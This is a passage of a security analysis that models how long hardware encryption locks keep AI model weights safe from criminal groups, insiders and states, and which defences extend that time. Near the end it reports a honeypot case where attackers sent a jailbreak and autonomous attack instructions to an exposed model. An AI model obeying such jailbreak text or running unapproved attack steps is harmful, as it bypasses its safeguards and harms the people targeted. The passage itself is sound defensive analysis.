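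Export controls are unlikely to stop a foreign laboratory from getting chips to practice on. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes a Houston businessman who pleaded guilty over a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of NVIDIA H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. A laboratory would need only a few dozen.

The row for a foreign state without site access is the most uncertain because the state may never find a way in. The security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker on the right part of a data centre's network could read and change the contents of a server's memory in under a minute, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack works only if certain protections are off, and NVIDIA said that strong memory access controls block it. The demonstration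 shows how exposed weights are on a badly configured server, but it isn't evidence that a remote attacker can defeat confidential computing.

Detection limits the damage only if it comes before the theft or leads to a penalty. Gekker and colleagues say the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. A state may therefore expect to escape punishment even if the victim identifies it.

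*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that physical attacks by states do not scale, because probing thousands of chips one by one would cost too much even for them. That cost helps protect against a state that wants to remove usage limits from a whole fleet, but a thief may need to open only one chip to get the weights. The unique secrets that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends for each security block would not protect the weights either, because every server that runs the model holds the same weights once it has decrypted them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious state threat. With a backdoor in place, the state would need no time to develop an attack on any model running on that chip generation.

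### How many models stay protected

In the worked example, an owner releases 16 models on one chip generation, one every three months. The next table shows how many get their full cover time if the attacker starts work when the chip ships. The lower number is based on each attacker's shortest development time and the higher number on the longest. Attackers outside the site need three months to get in, insiders need up to ten weeks to extract the key, and host states need a week.

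| Attacker | Six months (commercial lead) | Twelve months (research lead) | Thirty-six months (dangerous capability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 4 to 16 | 2 to 16 | 0 to 16 |
| Insider acting alone | 3 to 16 | 1 to 16 | 0 to 9 |
| Insider working for a state | 1 to 7 | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| Foreign state without site access | 2 to 8 | 0 to 6 | 0 |
| Host state without a leading chip industry | 3 to 15 | 1 to 13 | 0 to 5 |
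| Host state with a leading chip industry | 1 to 7 | 0 to 5 | 0 |

If the host's own firms designed the accelerator, every entry in the last row becomes zero. If the main processor handles the key, anyone who can work on an approved server can also access the stolen model, and every entry in the rows for insiders and host states becomes zero.

The lock works best against attackers who must wait for someone else's discovery or pay for their own. States with good laboratories defeat it for most models even at six months. According to the table, it gives no protection against these states for a dangerous capability, because even the longest development time, 24 months, is shorter than the cover time.

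### A criminal group and a new chip generation

Suppose an accelerator ships in month 0 and the owner releases a model on it in month 3. A criminal group starts work on the chip immediately and breaks it in 13 months, the same time hackers needed for the Nintendo Switch. The group then spends three months finding and bribing a technician. The technician, working in undisturbed hours, needs 2.3 months to extract the key, and the group needs another half a month to set up the model.

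With D = 13, A = 3, X = 2.3 and S = 0.5, the lock protects the model for

L(3) = (13 − 3) + 3 + 2.3 + 0.5 = 15.8 months.

That is longer than the six months needed for a commercial lead and the 12 needed for a research lead, but 20 months too short for a dangerous capability. If the model's value halves every four months, after 15.8 months the group gets 2^(−15.8/4), or 6.5 per cent, of the original value. If 30 per cent of that value never decays, the group gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.065, or about 35 per cent.

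The attack probably loses money as well. If a model could earn the group $1 million a month at release and that income halved every four months, its total income would be $1 million × 4/ln 2, or $5.8 million. The group would collect 6.5 per cent of that, about $370,000. To recover $1 million of research costs from a single model, the group would need one that could earn it $2.7 million a month at release.

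If development takes only six months, the lock lasts 8.8 months and the group collects about $1.3 million. The owner still keeps its commercial lead but loses its research lead. The group's proceeds would now pay for reverse engineering an older chip if the cost falls in the lower half of the estimated range.

The new accelerator makes no difference if the server beside it has one of the affected main processors and that processor handles the key. The group can copy the published attack before the model is released, and the technician needs one shift if they can also take control of the operating system. The lock then lasts about three and a half months, which is shorter than all three cover times, and the group gets 55 per cent of the value.

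Criminals also have much cheaper ways to use a good model. Sellers on underground markets offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. Some sellers replace an account for free if the AI company blocks it.

Others take over models that companies have left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that a decoy AI service run by the security company Symantec received more than 127,000 outside requests. One group sent it instructions for an automated agent to find targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, in up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions included a jailbreak, which is text meant to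 make the model ignore its safeguards.

Stolen access is limited because the provider can watch the account and a jailbreak may fail on the requests that matter most. A gang that needs a model without safeguards might still want the weights, but it can also download a free model that is a few months behind. Most criminals can therefore use a $6 subscription instead of mounting an expensive attack on a new chip.

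### A host state with a working attack

Now suppose that the owner releases a model in month 30 and runs it in a country whose laboratories finished their attack on the chip in month 24. Development adds nothing to the delay because max(24 − 30, 0) = 0. The state controls the building and already has accelerators, so A and S are also zero. Extraction takes a week, or about 0.25 months:

L(30) = 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 months.

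The state gets 96 per cent of the value. The lock falls short of the three cover times by nearly six months, nearly 12 months and nearly three years, so encrypting the weights makes almost no difference for this model.

The research is also cheap per model when the state spreads it over several models. If the research cost $10 million and each extraction costs $100,000, the eight models released from month 24 onwards cost the state $1.35 million each. Replacing the chips in month 36 would leave it only four models, at $2.6 million each. That is still little for a government, so the replacement would help the owner mainly by cutting off the state's supply of newer models.

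An owner that can't slow extraction can wait before sending a model to the site. Waiting nearly six months is enough to protect a commercial lead, and nearly 12 months is enough for a research lead. But by six months after a model's release, a free one is often about as good. Customers in the host country would be paying for something they could download, which removes much of the reason to run the site. Protecting a dangerous capability would take a wait of nearly three years, which amounts to never installing the model there.

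A delay in deploying the model has to cover every copy the host state can reach. If the same model is already running in a neighbouring country that shares intelligence with the host, withholding it from the host's site achieves little.

### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Laboratories extracted keys from processors in minutes, the Xbox One's security lasted 12 years, and RAND's experts gave the most capable states roughly even odds of succeeding against protected hardware. These results can be reconciled by separating the work of developing an attack from the work of repeating it.

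Smartcard evaluators already make this distinction. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores an attack in two phases. "Identification" covers finding and demonstrating the attack, and "exploitation" covers repeating it on another card, possibly by someone else following a written script. If identification reveals a master key shared by all cards, exploitation scores no points because no work remains.

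An attack scores more points for being slow to repeat than for being slow to develop. One that takes two years to develop and less than an hour to repeat scores 6 points for time, while one that takes a few days to develop and ten weeks to repeat scores 10. A product needs at least 16 points in total to earn any resistance rating, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips.

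ENISA calls an attack "not practical" if it takes too long to be useful to the attacker, which is close to the idea of cover time. How long is too long depends on the system around the chip. An attack that takes a week is useless against a lost bank card that is deactivated within days, but one that takes a year may still be useful if the card contains a key that works across the whole system. ENISA suggests three to five years as a worst-case limit, because a generation of cards normally stays in use that long. A model that runs under one weight key on thousands of servers resembles the card with the system-wide key.

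The difference between developing an attack and repeating it also explains most of the conflict between the laboratory and console results. The 3 to 45 minutes measured in laboratories are repetition times, while the years that consoles lasted are mostly development time. Once someone had broken the Xbox One, repeating the attack took less than six hours on average. The processors attacked in TEE.fail had also been on sale for at least a year when the paper appeared.

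It does not explain why developing an attack took under a year for AMD's EPYC Milan and 12 years for the Xbox One. Accelerators may be more like the processors than the console, since their makers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Attacks may have been developed in secret before any were published, so the evidence can't settle whether a state would need six months or four years.

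Expert ratings don't help to choose between those figures, because each rating covers a whole operation and gives no estimate of when it would succeed. Certificates don't help much either, because they are based on far less work than a state could put into an attack. ENISA expects testing of a new smartcard chip to take about three person-months, while RAND assumes 1,000 people and several years for a top-priority state operation.

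### Which input changes the verdict

The baseline is the host state without a leading chip industry. It needs 24 months to develop its attack and a week for each theft, and each model needs six months of protection. Seven of the 16 models then get full protection. The table shows the effect of halving or doubling one input.

| Input | Baseline | Models protected at half the baseline | Models protected at twice the baseline |
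|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | 24 months | 3 | 15 |
| Cover time | 6 months | 8 | 5 |
| Access, extraction and set-up | 1 week | 7 | 7 |

Development time affects the result more than any other input, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Raising it from 12 to 48 months changes the result from the lock failing for most models to the lock protecting nearly all of them. If development takes less than 36 months, the lock does not protect even the first model with a dangerous capability for long enough.

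Doubling the repeat time from one week to two makes no difference. A repeat time of five months would fully protect only eight of the 16 models, while six months would protect all of them. The jump comes partly from using a fixed cover time. If a model's value halves every four months, a thief gets 42 per cent of it after five months and 35 per cent after six, so the real improvement is gradual.

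The attacker may also have started before the chip went on sale, for example by studying an older generation with the same weakness. If an attack would normally take 24 months to develop, but there is a 50 per cent chance that one already exists when the chip ships, the expected number of protected models falls from seven to three and a half.

### Faster replacement, server-held keys and fewer sites

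The table shows what each defence adds for the model released in month 30. An attack on the old generation has existed since month 24. The outsider is a group that uses the published method and a bribed technician.

| Change | Extra protection against the outsider | Extra protection against the host state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (the lock lasts 5.8 months) | 0 (the lock lasts a week) |
| New chip generation in month 24 that resists for 24 months | 18 months | 18 months |
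| New chip generation in month 24 that resists for 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| Server-held key, with the break undetected | 0 | 0 |
| Five sites instead of 20 | About 7 months on average | 0, unless the owner leaves that country |

Replacing the chips every two years adds the most protection, provided that the new design doesn't share the old weakness. Some generations close important gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory but its Blackwell successor, the B100, does. This would explain why researchers found readable data in the H100's memory while Asad and Grunseid describe Blackwell's as encrypted. An attacker who opens a B100 would have to defeat that encryption as well.

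However, new chips are not usable on the day they launch. When *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared, no cloud company offered the B100 with confidential computing switched on. Attackers can study a chip from its launch, so if the feature arrives six months later, the owner loses six of the 24 months before running any model. Larger changes take longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that removing design flaws from on-chip security features could mean replacing millions of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that new chip mechanisms take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough chips.

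Server-held keys protect a model permanently if the owner retires it and deletes its key before the attack is ready, and otherwise they add no protection. They add none for the month-30 model while the break stays secret, because the server keeps sending keys to machines that the state can read.

Newer systems for controlling keys have the same limit. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a model's builder set conditions for decryption and withdraw access later. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, although the public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the accelerator's cryptographic checks. The owner cannot tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has already extracted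 the chip's signing key, so withdrawing access protects later models only once the owner knows about the break.

Fewer sites make it harder for outsiders to get in. Suppose a group has a 2 per cent chance each month of finding a willing technician at any one site. By the earlier formula for a leak among many chips, its monthly chance of finding at least one is 33 per cent with 20 sites and 10 per cent with five. The average wait rises from three months to about ten. With the time for extraction and set-up added, five sites protect the month-30 model for about 13 months on average, long enough for a commercial or research lead. However, the group still has a 26 per cent chance of finding a willing technician within three months at five sites.

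The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by keeping each weight enclave, an isolated group of systems with direct access to the weights, inside a single building. It also limits how much data can leave the enclave over the network. Against a host state, the number of sites matters less than which countries they are in. Closing 15 sites in other countries doesn't delay a state that still has one on its territory, but closing that one forces the state to attack as an outsider.
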